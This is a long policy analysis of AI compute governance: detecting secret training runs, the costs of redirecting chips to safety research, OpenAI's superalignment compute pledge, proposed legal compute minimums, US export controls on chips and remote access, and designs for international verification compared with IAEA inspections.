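If each site has a 0.1 per cent chance of exposing the project in a year, a project with 34 sites has a 3 per cent chance of exposure that year. With 625 sites the chance is 46 per cent, and with 4,706 it is 99 per cent. In practice the chances are not independent, because fear or loyalty can affect a whole workforce. Many employees might also think they were maintaining ordinary computers.

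Rewards could make people more willing to report. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their information. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the US Senate had passed by May 2026, would create a similar scheme for chip smuggling. Rahman suggests also offering rewards for reporting secret training runs. Rewards would work much less well if a country's government ran the project, since anyone who reported it would risk prison and might have no safe way to collect the money.

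Financial investigators could look for the hardware purchases. A training run on the scale of Llama 3.1 405B would need $441 million of hardware, and a private company would struggle to explain that sum to its auditors and banks, but a state can hide it in a military budget. Foreign intelligence agencies would then have to rely on informants, intercepted messages and defectors, and their chances of success are hard to quantify.

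Finding one secret site could expose others, because its equipment, staff and payments may lead inspectors to them. Rahman advises inspecting suspected sites at the same time, since training that uses newer methods can continue after some sites go offline. He doubts that any single measure would stop a determined state, but expects that a registry, whistleblowers, inspections and intelligence together could reveal a secret project.

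The AI Futures Project counts a diversion as successful if it leaves no unambiguous evidence, and officials can suspect a diversion for a long time without proving it. American officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, could demand Nvidia's records, and visited the company with Singapore's help, but had not announced any charges by late November 2026. Two years is long enough to finish several secret training runs, so governments would have to decide in advance how much evidence justifies an inspection or a penalty.

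## What would it take to redirect a share of computing power?

Monitoring shows a government how AI chips are used but doesn't redirect them. To do that, a government could buy or build capacity for the purpose it favours, set minimum shares for particular uses by law, or take over chips in an emergency. A company could also pledge part of its own capacity, as OpenAI has tried. Governments have tried buying capacity on a small scale. The compulsory options, legal minimums and emergency takeovers, have no real precedent for AI chips.

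### What 1 per cent would cost

The yearly cost of renting chips is the number of chips, times the hours in a year, times the hourly price. With the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 and a price of $2 an hour, redirecting 1 per cent would cost:

200,000 × 8,760 × $2 = $3.5 billion

Both inputs are now too low. The stock had reached about 31 million by mid-2026, so 1 per cent is 310,000. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that H100 rents rose 40 per cent as demand for AI models soared, and an investment site's article, *H100 GPU Rental Rates Surge 40% to $2.35/Hour*, puts the new price at $2.35 an hour. Renting at short notice costs more, and Narahari (2026), in *H100 Rental Price in September 2026*, cites a market median of $3.39. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) lists $5.97 for time bought in advance on Amazon's cloud.

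| Price | Per chip-hour | 310,000 H100s for a year |
|---|---|---|
| After the 40% rise | $2.35 | $6.4 billion |
| Median without a long contract | $3.39 | $9.2 billion |
| Amazon, prepaid | $5.97 | $16.2 billion |

A government that rented for a whole year would probably pay close to the lower prices. Newer chips also tend to do more work per dollar than the H100, which would reduce the bill. But trying to rent 1 per cent of the world's AI chips during a shortage would push the price up.

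So $6 billion to $9 billion a year is a reasonable guess. That is a lot for a research programme but not for the AI industry. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

### Public computing programmes

A government can buy capacity without new powers over companies. The legislature approves the money and the government signs a contract. Britain spent £225 million on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol that opened fully in July 2025. It has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each about as fast as an H100. That is less than 0.02 per cent of the world's stock in mid-2026. Reaching 1 per cent would take 57 such machines and cost nearly £13 billion.

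In January 2024, the US National Science Foundation launched a pilot of a National AI Research Resource, which offers academics time on government machines and on capacity that companies donate. Programmes like this let researchers run experiments they couldn't otherwise afford. But they also serve medicine, climate science and many other fields, so only part of their capacity goes to AI safety.

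The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which has a narrower purpose, offers researchers grants, access to compute and mentoring from the institute's scientists, Republic World (2026) reports. It makes sense to give researchers both funding and compute, because neither is much use to them without the other.

A government could also build at a much larger scale. The New Carlisle campus cost $35 billion for about 700,000 H100-equivalents, or $50,000 each. At that price, 310,000 of them, or 1 per cent of the world's stock, would cost $15.5 billion before electricity and staff. Renting the same number at $2.35 an hour each would cost about as much over two and a half years. If the stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, the government's share would fall from 1 per cent to 0.4 per cent within a year unless it added more machines.

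In the short run, such a government purchase would also mostly take chips from other buyers, because the high-bandwidth memory needed to make more is sold out.

### OpenAI's 20 per cent

A public pledge usually has no legal force unless the company puts it in a contract. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged to use "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for superintelligence alignment, the problem of getting AI systems much smarter than people to follow human intentions. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) also announced a new team for this work, led by co-founder Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike.

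Less than a year later both men had resigned and OpenAI had dissolved the team, which had about 25 members. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune it had never received anything close to 20 per cent (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). The team got its chips through the company's ordinary quarterly budget, and managers routinely refused its requests for more. Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions. But Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", which supports part of the sources' account.

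OpenAI's promise of computing power was also unclear. One source said the team never learned whether it was due 20 per cent every year for four years, 5 per cent a year, or very little until the fourth year.

The phrase "secured to date" mattered even more, because it fixed the pledge at 20 per cent of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Epoch AI estimates that the company's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. At that rate, the pledged amount would be 5 per cent of OpenAI's total after one year, 1.25 per cent after two and 0.3 per cent after three, so the company could have kept its promise in full while using a trivial share of its chips on the problem.

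In August 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was committed to giving at least 20 per cent of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company", as NDTV reported. This differs from the original pledge, whose announcement expected many teams to contribute but described the safety of current products such as ChatGPT as separate work. A company-wide total could include tests and filters that OpenAI would have run anyway.

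### Minimum shares set by law

A law could require companies to devote a minimum share of their compute to certain uses, whether or not they would do so voluntarily. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, proposes two such minimums for companies that develop frontier models. These companies would have to use at least 70 per cent of their compute to run models for outside customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research that they publish, which would leave at most 5 per cent for developing more capable models.

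The aim is to slow the development of dangerous capabilities while letting companies earn money from their existing models. Setting the customer share at 100 per cent would amount to a pause, which the group suggests as a stopgap if the government has had no time to prepare.

No such law exists. The group assumes that the US federal government would enforce the minimums, and notes that some of its proposals might need approval from Congress. The nearest precedents come from other industries. India, for example, requires its domestic commercial banks to direct 40 per cent of their lending to priority sectors such as farming and small businesses. Banks that fall short can buy certificates from banks that exceed the target. The rule does steer credit, but the regulator has added sectors over the years, such as renewable energy, and the list is now broad.

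A company could get around the rule on outside customers by having a friendly firm generate training data with the company's model, counting that as customer work, and buying the data back. To prevent this, the AI Futures Project would forbid companies from buying AI-generated data from outside or training on their customers' data. Auditors inside the companies would check how the companies used their chips.

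Regulators would also have to decide which chips to count as a company's. A rule based on ownership would miss most of the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use, because they rent them. It would count too many for Google, which owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which Google DeepMind used 1.6 million. If the regulator counted all of them and treated everything outside DeepMind as customer work, 68 per cent of Google's computing power would qualify even if DeepMind used none of its chips to serve customers.

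Customers pay for the 70 per cent, so it is not a pure cost, but the safety minimum would be expensive. Anthropic's compute spending in late 2026 was close to $40 billion a year, so a 5 per cent minimum would come to about $2 billion a year and a 25 per cent minimum to about $10 billion.

### Why companies would have to publish the research

Most minimum-share rules require somebody to decide what counts toward the share. This is very hard for safety research, because the company knows far more about its work than the regulator does, and much research improves both safety and capability. OpenAI's 2023 announcement lists reinforcement learning from human feedback as a technique for aligning AI, but the technique also helped make ChatGPT popular. OpenAI also planned to build a roughly human-level automated researcher to work on alignment, which could probably do other AI research too.

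The AI Futures Project tries to avoid the question by proposing that companies must publish the results of whatever they do with the safety share and, with some exceptions, the code. Suppose an experiment costs $10 million and finds a training method worth $30 million to a company that alone knows it. If the company can keep the method secret, it makes a profit of $20 million. If it has to publish, its rivals copy the method and most of the $30 million disappears, but the experiment still costs $10 million. The company would do better to use the safety share for something else.

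Complete openness might lead companies to keep their best models and methods out of the safety experiments. The group would therefore let companies withhold some code, such as code that reveals a model's design, and ask auditors to approve further exceptions. The auditors would see the full records and make sure that companies published any progress on capabilities.

The minimum would start at about 5 per cent, low enough to do little harm even if companies spent all of it on capabilities. The government would adjust the rules until they produced useful safety research without too much progress on capabilities, and only then raise the minimum to about 25 per cent.

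This arrangement mostly removes a reason to cheat, but it gives companies little reason to do good safety research. A company could meet the minimum by running huge, dull experiments and publishing them all. The proposal would also let companies give the compute to outside safety nonprofits, which would at least want to use it well. Prompt publication matters too, because a company that published a result a year late would have had a year's advantage from it. Publication also helps every reader, including developers in countries without a similar rule.

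The group considers another version "competitive" with its own. In that version, auditors would check that the work was safety research and estimate how much each company's frontier models would gain from it. Companies could keep more secrets, but the scheme would again depend on the judgement that publication was meant to replace.

### How much would the minimums slow AI?

The AI Futures Project estimated the effect with its own model of AI progress. The group assumed that the minimums begin when AI can fully automate software engineering, which its members expect, on their median forecasts, between 2027 and 2030. It also assumed that companies use the remaining 5 per cent for capabilities research, and that the safety research advances capabilities as much as using another 5 per cent for capabilities research would. Capabilities research therefore gets the equivalent of 10 per cent of each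 company's compute.

In the model, the minimums slow progress, but they add most of the extra time while AI systems are still relatively weak. The group would prefer most of that time to come when systems are more capable, because it expects more danger then, and more useful help from AI with safety research. It suggests instead letting companies use an AI model for AI research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier, which would slow progress more at that stage.

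A rough calculation gives a sense of scale. OpenAI used about half its compute for research in 2025, so a fall to the equivalent of 10 per cent would be a fivefold cut. If its total compute grew fourfold a year, research would be back at its old level after:

ln 5 / ln 4 = 1.16 years

The calculated delay is 14 months, or 20 months if the total grew 2.6-fold a year. The calculation leaves out algorithmic improvements and AI systems that speed up AI research, so the real delay could be quite different.

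The group thinks China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, partly because Chinese companies learn so much from American models. It concludes that a rule in the United States alone could gain at most a year or so, whereas an international rule could gain many years.

### Emergency powers

In an emergency, the US government would probably turn to the Defense Production Act of 1950. The Act lets the President require companies to accept government orders and fill them before other customers' orders. The President can also allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence, which the Act defines broadly. Congress has to renew the main powers every few years.

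In March 2020 President Trump used the Defense Production Act to order General Motors to make ventilators for Covid-19 patients. The company and its partner Ventec had already begun preparing, and they delivered 30,000 by early September under a $489 million contract. In October 2023 President Biden used the Act to make AI developers report their largest training runs, but Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Neither president used the Act to reassign AI chips, and nobody has tested in court whether safety research would qualify as national defence.

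Chips would be easier to convert than a car factory because an operator can load new software within hours. But the chips are usually in use, so the government would take them from hospitals, banks and other paying customers as well as from AI developers. It would also need the operator's staff to run them.

Redirecting chips by force doesn't necessarily make AI safer, either. The AI Futures Project mentions the Act as a way to control the supply of compute, and cites one ending of its earlier scenario *AI 2027*, in which the President uses the Act to move most of the compute of several trailing companies to the leading one.

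Governments may not need force if companies agree on the cause. In March 2020 the White House, IBM and the US Department of Energy organised a consortium of companies, universities and laboratories that volunteered supercomputer time for research on Covid-19. It supported more than 100 projects. The donated time was a modest sacrifice, however, and didn't help the donors' rivals overtake them. A frontier developer would be less likely to volunteer a quarter of its chips, because it would give up much more and could fall behind its rivals.

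### Would the redirected chips do any good?

A minimum redirects no computing power if companies already meet it. If a developer spends 6 per cent of its compute on work that qualifies as safety research, a 5 per cent rule produces only paperwork and some publications. Regulators would need to know the share before the rule began, which gives companies a reason to understate it at first and relabel existing work later. Requiring publication discourages relabelling, because a company has to reveal whatever it relabels, but the deterrent is weaker for routine testing, much of which contains few secrets worth protecting.

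It is also unclear whether safety research lacks chips or people. A quarter of the 6.1 million H100-equivalents that the five leading developers used at the end of 2025 would be about 1.5 million, or 1,500 for each of 1,000 researchers. Renting 1,500 H100-equivalents at $2.35 an hour each would cost $31 million a year, and few people have a plan for spending that much well. OpenAI's team ran short of computing power, but it had about 25 members and received only a small part of the share it was promised.

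The AI Futures Project argues that some safety work needs a lot of compute, including large experiments and the use of AI systems to monitor other AI systems. If AI systems could do much of the research, chips could partly substitute for people. But people would still have to check the results, and the research would depend on AI systems whose trustworthiness is still in question. A small minimum share that grows as researchers find uses for it therefore looks more sensible than requiring 25 per cent at once.

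Growth in computing power weakens redirection as a way to slow AI. If somebody redirects a share s of the world's AI chips while the stock grows 2.6-fold a year, the remaining chips match the whole of the old stock after t years:

t = ln[1 / (1 − s)] / ln 2.6

| Share redirected | Time until the remainder matches the old total |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4 days |
| 10% | 40 days |
| 25% | 110 days |
| 90% | 2 years 5 months |

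Redirecting 1 per cent could still transform safety research, because the field would gain 310,000 chips, and that number would grow with the total stock. But it would do almost nothing to slow everyone else. To hold capabilities research at a constant amount of compute, a government would have to keep lowering the share allowed for it. If a company's total compute grew fourfold a year, the 5 per cent left for that research would have to fall to 1.25 per cent after one year and 0.3 per cent after two.

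## Which institutions would be needed, and which exist?

If a government limits how a company uses its compute, someone has to set and adjust the limit, check that the company complies, hear its objections and punish violations. Monitoring schemes require the same work, and someone must also keep the list of chips. The table shows who did this work in late 2026.

| Function | Who does it now | What is missing |
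|---|---|---|
| Making rules | The EU, California and New York for large models; the US government for exported chips | A rule that binds rival powers |
| Registration | The EU lists large models; American exporters report some shipments | A list of individual chips |
| Inspection | American officials check selected exports | Anyone who can verify what a foreign data centre computes |
| Settling disputes | Courts and the regulators themselves | A body that both the United States and China accept |
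| Penalties | Regulators, prosecutors and courts | An agreed penalty for a state that cheats |
| Adjusting thresholds | The European Commission and the US government | An agreed way to choose the number |

### The American export-control bureau

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) comes closest to doing all six jobs for AI chips. It writes American export rules, licenses sales, checks shipments abroad and fines violators, but it has few people for the work. Congress's audit office, GAO, found that BIS's funded positions rose from 403 in 2013 to 585 in 2024, and that the bureau had no long-term plan for how many staff it needed.

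The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked for $303 million and 830 positions in its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025). Congress gave it $235 million, as Torres reports in *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026), which is about what Anthropic spends on compute in two days. For 2027, BIS wants $450 million and 1,077 positions, including 290 more enforcement agents, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*. A Senate bill would provide $414.2 million, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*.

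BIS completed 1,840 checks on exported goods in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, all but 54 after shipment, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. Officers based at American embassies did about 88 per cent of them. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* counts 25 such officers, which makes an average of roughly 65 checks each, and chips were only one of the goods they had to check. Spot checks of a chip registry at 500 data centres would alone take 115 inspectors.

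Penalties have grown much faster than staff, from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, which is more than BIS's budget. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told Congress in July 2026 that his investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle, according to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era* (2026).

The Atlantic reported that the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, had also assigned some of those investigators to guard Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026), which relays the story, says that BIS has fewer than 200 special agents and that three or four typically served on the detail at a time. The department confirmed the temporary assignments and cited threats against Lutnick. Former officials told CBS that up to 50 skilled employees had left in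 18 months. Nobody has shown that the guard duty or the departures delayed a particular smuggling case.

The Megaspeed case shows how much depends on the Commerce Department. BIS began investigating the company in 2024 but did not add it to the Entity List, which restricts sales of American technology to named companies, until 23 November 2026. According to RedState, the Treasury and three other agencies had supported the listing, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Commerce "has the pen". On the day of the listing, Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive under pressure from President Trump. A trade expert told The Atlantic that the listing's wording might still let Megaspeed obtain many types of AI chips.

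### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

On 16 November 2026, BIS released a rule on renting chips abroad to Chinese companies, which took effect three days later. It sets the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP) for access by companies based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The licence requirement covers chip suppliers and data centres that start serving such customers after buying the chips.

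TPP multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it works on. For an H100 working with 8-bit numbers:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

12,000,000 / 15,832 = 758 chips

The Vanguard USA (2026) cites TechCrunch for the same conversion, rounded to 750. At 30 per cent of their peak speed on 16-bit numbers, 758 H100s could perform about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year. That is a small fraction of the compute used to train Grok 4, but nearly twice Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp. The rule therefore makes it hard to rent enough chips for a frontier training run, but does not stop a company that can catch up with little compute.

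The limit is strict compared with earlier rules. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government never enforced and has now rescinded, would have let each customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). That is about 1,700 H100s.

Dividing the chips among connected buildings doesn't avoid the limit. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS adds up capacity across "linked data centers", which share resources and operate as one. A Chinese company might still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators and use them for separate jobs. Using the chips together to train one model would arguably make the data centres linked.

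Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule exempts computing used only for systems that recommend products or content. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January and could still change the details.

### Who checks the customers?

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), chip sellers, data centres and foreign chip factories must investigate who owns or controls their customers. The bureau has too few people to do these checks itself. A seller must obtain records of the data centre's own checks. If the data centre can't or won't supply them, the rule presumes that the seller knows of a violation (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). The seller must also consider whether an otherwise acceptable customer is training a model for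 a Chinese company.

This gives sellers a strong reason to question their customers, but no reliable way to check the answers. The people who set up shell companies to buy smuggled chips could use similar companies to rent chips. A seller with no power to demand bank records or enter a customer's building might accept false ownership papers.

The Commerce Department had proposed a more direct rule in January 2024. It would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of all foreign customers and report those training large models that could be used for cyberattacks. The department hadn't finalised the rule when Trump revoked one of the executive orders behind it a year later. The proposal would have covered foreign customers who rent chips inside the United States, whereas the November rule applies to data centres abroad.

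The new rule also creates part of a registry. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient has an American parent company. For these exempt sales, suppliers must report the parties, destination, product and quantity each month, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The article doesn't list serial numbers among the required details. BIS could therefore learn that a company sent 5,000 chips to Malaysia, but an inspector there couldn't use the report to check whether the chips in the racks were the same ones. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres in his country will have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

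Lawyers doubt that BIS has the authority for all of this. BIS used to advise that renting out computing capacity fell outside export controls, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS itself had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its powers to cloud services, which has not become law. BIS now says its rules have covered some of these arrangements since 2023, a claim that National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks. The dispute may be hard to settle, because American law exempts most export-control decisions from ordinary court review.

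The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) didn't decide on its remote access rule alone. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The law firm WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the agencies disagreed about issuing it.

American policy has also changed direction several times in two years. In January 2026 BIS began to consider sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, after normally refusing them (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026)). The conditions included customer checks, safeguards on remote access and independent testing in the United States, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy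 for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). This suggests that a government can exchange access to chips for some monitoring. But a buyer might not accept permanent monitoring in return for access that the next rule could remove.

Congress could help BIS get more tips from informants by passing the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act. If the act had covered BIS's $252 million settlement with the equipment maker Applied Materials, an informant could have received 10 to 30 per cent of it, or between $25 million and $76 million. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that BIS would have to open a formal investigation within 60 days of a credible report and update the informant every 30 days. The act would also bar employers from retaliating against informants.

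The bill still needs the House's approval and the President's signature. A new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, with Democrats in control of both houses, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). If the bill hasn't become law by then, it must be reintroduced.

### Compute thresholds in law

Three laws use training compute to decide which AI developers have extra duties:

| Law | Threshold | Largest fine | In force |
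|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat | January 2027 |

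None of them limits how much compute a developer may use. A developer that crosses the threshold must, for example, assess risks, publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

The European Union has the most complete set of functions. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute used, and the Commission decides. The Commission also publishes a list of the models covered and can change the threshold without a new act of parliament. In California, the Department of Technology will recommend changes each year, but the legislature has to make them.

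A single $1 million fine in California would hardly affect Anthropic's budget, because the company spends that much on compute about every 13 minutes. A fine of three per cent of worldwide turnover would affect a large company's budget far more.

The United States has also had federal thresholds. The reporting order that Trump revoked in January 2025 applied to training runs above 10²⁶ operations. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required a licence to export the weights of unpublished models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations (Wiley Rein, *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI*, 2025). The November rule removed that control.

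### Three designs for an international agreement

No existing body checks how states use AI chips. Researchers have proposed several designs, and three of them show how differently such an agreement could work:

| | MIRI's draft agreement | Oxford verification scheme | Whole-lab inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | The United States and China, then as many states as possible | Any states willing to check each other | The United States and China |
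| Powers | Ban large training runs, monitor chips and restrict research | Check rules on data-centre computing while protecting secrets | Enter AI companies and read their records |
| Preparation | In stages; MIRI thinks it could work with current technology | About five years of serious effort | Short, once both governments agree |
| New technology | Little at first, tamper-resistant chips later | Special hardware and a jointly checked data centre | None |

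Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose the strictest design in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at MIRI and think that superintelligence built with current methods would probably be disastrous. An executive council, initially the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and a technical body would coordinate the checks. States would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s (which cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility.

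Sixteen H100s would take more than six years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP at the speed that Sastry and colleagues assume, or about half that time with 8-bit numbers. The limit on unmonitored chips would therefore help enforce the ban on large runs fairly well, unless someone links several small sites. It would do little to enforce the approval rule, because the same 16 chips could perform 10²² FLOP in 24 days with no inspector present.

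The ban would set a limit well below the compute developers already use. It would rule out repeating the training of DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, models anyone can download, which took about four and five times the permitted amount. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs. They also want to restrict research that leads towards superintelligence, since better algorithms would make any fixed limit less effective. They think thousands or tens of thousands of people do such research. Officials would interview these researchers and rely on whistleblowers and intelligence gathering.

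Some proposals require finding the chips that companies already own, even though new chips will soon outnumber them. The old chips could still do as much computing as before, and whether they are enough for a secret project depends on their number rather than their share of the world's total.

Harack and colleagues designed the Oxford scheme for deliberately hard conditions. They assume that developers can train models across many small sites with little loss, that algorithms improve quickly, that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might cover even that work. Their design combines special-purpose checking hardware in data centres with a separate data centre that both sides have verified.

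Under those assumptions, they judge that states could already verify an agreement to pool resources, such as a joint laboratory, because the members would see what the laboratory did. Rules for data centres would need five years of work before states could verify them, and detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons would still be hard to verify after that time.

Taking five years to prepare such a system may be too slow. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, notes that leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect AI to do all AI research and development by 2028. If they are even roughly right, the system would be ready only after the change that many of its supporters want it to govern.

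Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, propose to avoid the wait by having each country send inspectors into the other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could walk through the offices and data centres, question employees, and read internal messages, code and records of what the chips were doing, but they couldn't change anything. AI systems would help them search the records. Companies already keep much of this information for their own purposes.

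Such inspectors could enforce more specific rules than a limit on FLOP. They might stop a company from letting AI systems start training runs by themselves, or allow post-training in medicine but not in hacking. They could also tell whether a group of chips was producing answers for customers or for reinforcement learning, which is the hardest distinction to make with the technical methods.

One objection is that each country would learn the other's AI secrets. Choussat and Khoja reply that states can steal most of them anyway, through bribed employees, hacking and staff who change jobs. That may be true of companies with poor security. But theft takes effort and may yield only part of the method, while an inspector would get the rest legally. If one side had better algorithms, it would also reveal more than it learned.

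They compare their inspectors with the American and Russian ones who counted each other's nuclear warheads. The nuclear inspectors had much narrower access. Under the New START treaty, for example, the host could cover the warheads so that inspectors could count them without learning their design. Inspectors who read an AI company's code would see the equivalent of the design. A closer precedent for the resident inspectors is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which each side kept a team at the gate of one of the other's missile plants for 13 years. But those teams checked what left the factory and didn't have access to the engineers' correspondence.

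Whole-lab inspection also works only in laboratories that inspectors know about. Choussat and Khoja would look for the others by comparing chipmakers' production and sales records with the chips in declared projects, then checking satellite images and electricity use. Their proposal therefore needs a chip registry too, and records from Huawei as well as Nvidia.

The three designs could follow one another. Human inspectors could start work while engineers built the Oxford team's hardware, then give up some of their access once it worked. MIRI's draft has a similar sequence, with physical access first and tamper-resistant chips later.

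### How far does the nuclear comparison go?

The IAEA is the usual model for an AI inspectorate. In the early 2020s, its roughly 280 inspectors checked civilian nuclear material in nearly 190 states and at about 1,300 facilities and other locations. This cost about €150 million a year, less than the budget of the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

The agency bases its work on the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material needed for a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Inspectors aim to detect the loss of one significant quantity of weapon-ready material within about a month. All the material under safeguards came to more than 220,000 significant quantities. The table compares one significant quantity with the groups of chips an AI inspectorate might look for, using the stock of 31 million H100-equivalents.

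| What inspectors must detect | Share of everything they watch |
|---|---|
| Chips for a run like Grok 4's (195,000 for 100 days) | 1 in 160 |
| Chips for a 10²⁵ FLOP run (3,900 for 100 days) | 1 in 8,000 |
| One significant quantity of nuclear material | 1 in 220,000 |
| MIRI's limit on unmonitored chips (16 H100s) | 1 in 1.9 million |

By this measure, looking for the largest training runs is therefore much less demanding than the IAEA's task, while enforcing MIRI's limit is about nine times as demanding. The comparison is rough because the IAEA measures and seals material at known sites instead of sampling it all at random.

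The International Atomic Energy Agency has been good at checking what states declare. In 1992, its samples from North Korea contradicted the country's account of how much plutonium it had made. Inspectors also verified in the early 1990s that South Africa had dismantled its nuclear weapons programme.

Undeclared work has been a bigger problem. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, partly at a site that inspectors visited regularly. The agency responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors access to more places in countries that accept it. Even so, it was an Iranian opposition group that publicly revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002.

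Detecting a violation hasn't always stopped it. North Korea expelled inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 2002 and tested a nuclear bomb four years later. The IAEA can only report a violation to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. An AI agreement between those two countries would need another way to respond to violations, since either country could block Council action against itself.

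Chips are easier to inspect than uranium in one respect, because each chip can be identified individually. A plant that handles tonnes of nuclear material in liquid or powder form can never measure it perfectly, so a small theft may be hard to distinguish from a measurement error.

In most other respects, chips are harder to control than uranium. Enriching uranium leaves particles that inspectors can collect on a cloth, but a forbidden training run leaves no such residue. A chip can switch from permitted to forbidden work within a day, for a customer on another continent. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb stays roughly constant, whereas the number of chips needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. And a state that obtains one forbidden model can copy it as often as it likes.

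### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. After Trump met Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for dealing with AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. Exchanging warnings and views is useful, but it falls far short of a limit on training or a right to inspect.

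The Institute for Progress wants American officials to use the dialogue to write risk guidelines with China and prepare ways to verify them. It also proposes an AI Verification Consortium, which would bring AI companies together with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body. The consortium would set up test equipment, run prize competitions and coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data centre. The institute proposes a budget of at least $84 million a year for the center, though that money would also have to cover the center's other work.

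This proposal is for research rather than an inspectorate. Its advantage is that the two governments don't need to agree on a slowdown first. If they later wanted one, tested equipment could save them years. The institute is cautious about slowing AI and would act only if automated AI research crossed a defined danger threshold.

### Why would either side join, and stay?

A state has less reason to cheat if it expects to be caught and to suffer for it. Let d be the chance of detection, G the gain from cheating undetected and L the loss if caught. Cheating is worthwhile on average when:

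(1 − d) × G > d × L

With the 90 per cent chance of detection in Shavit's example, cheating is worthwhile only if the gain is more than nine times the loss. That would deter most smugglers, but it may not deter a government that expects superintelligence to give it lasting military dominance, because the gain could seem almost unlimited. The same government might stay out of the race if it thought the winner would lose control of the technology, since the gain would then be negative. Agreement about the danger could therefore do more to sustain a deal than further improvements in inspection.

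The United States is ahead in AI, so it has more to give up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if it paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months, so it would gain little by stopping alone and could gain much more if China stopped too. China has far fewer chips and might welcome a limit on a race that it is losing. But if the agreement let everyone keep their chips for inference, American companies would keep most of the world's AI computing power, and China might see the deal as a way to preserve their advantage.

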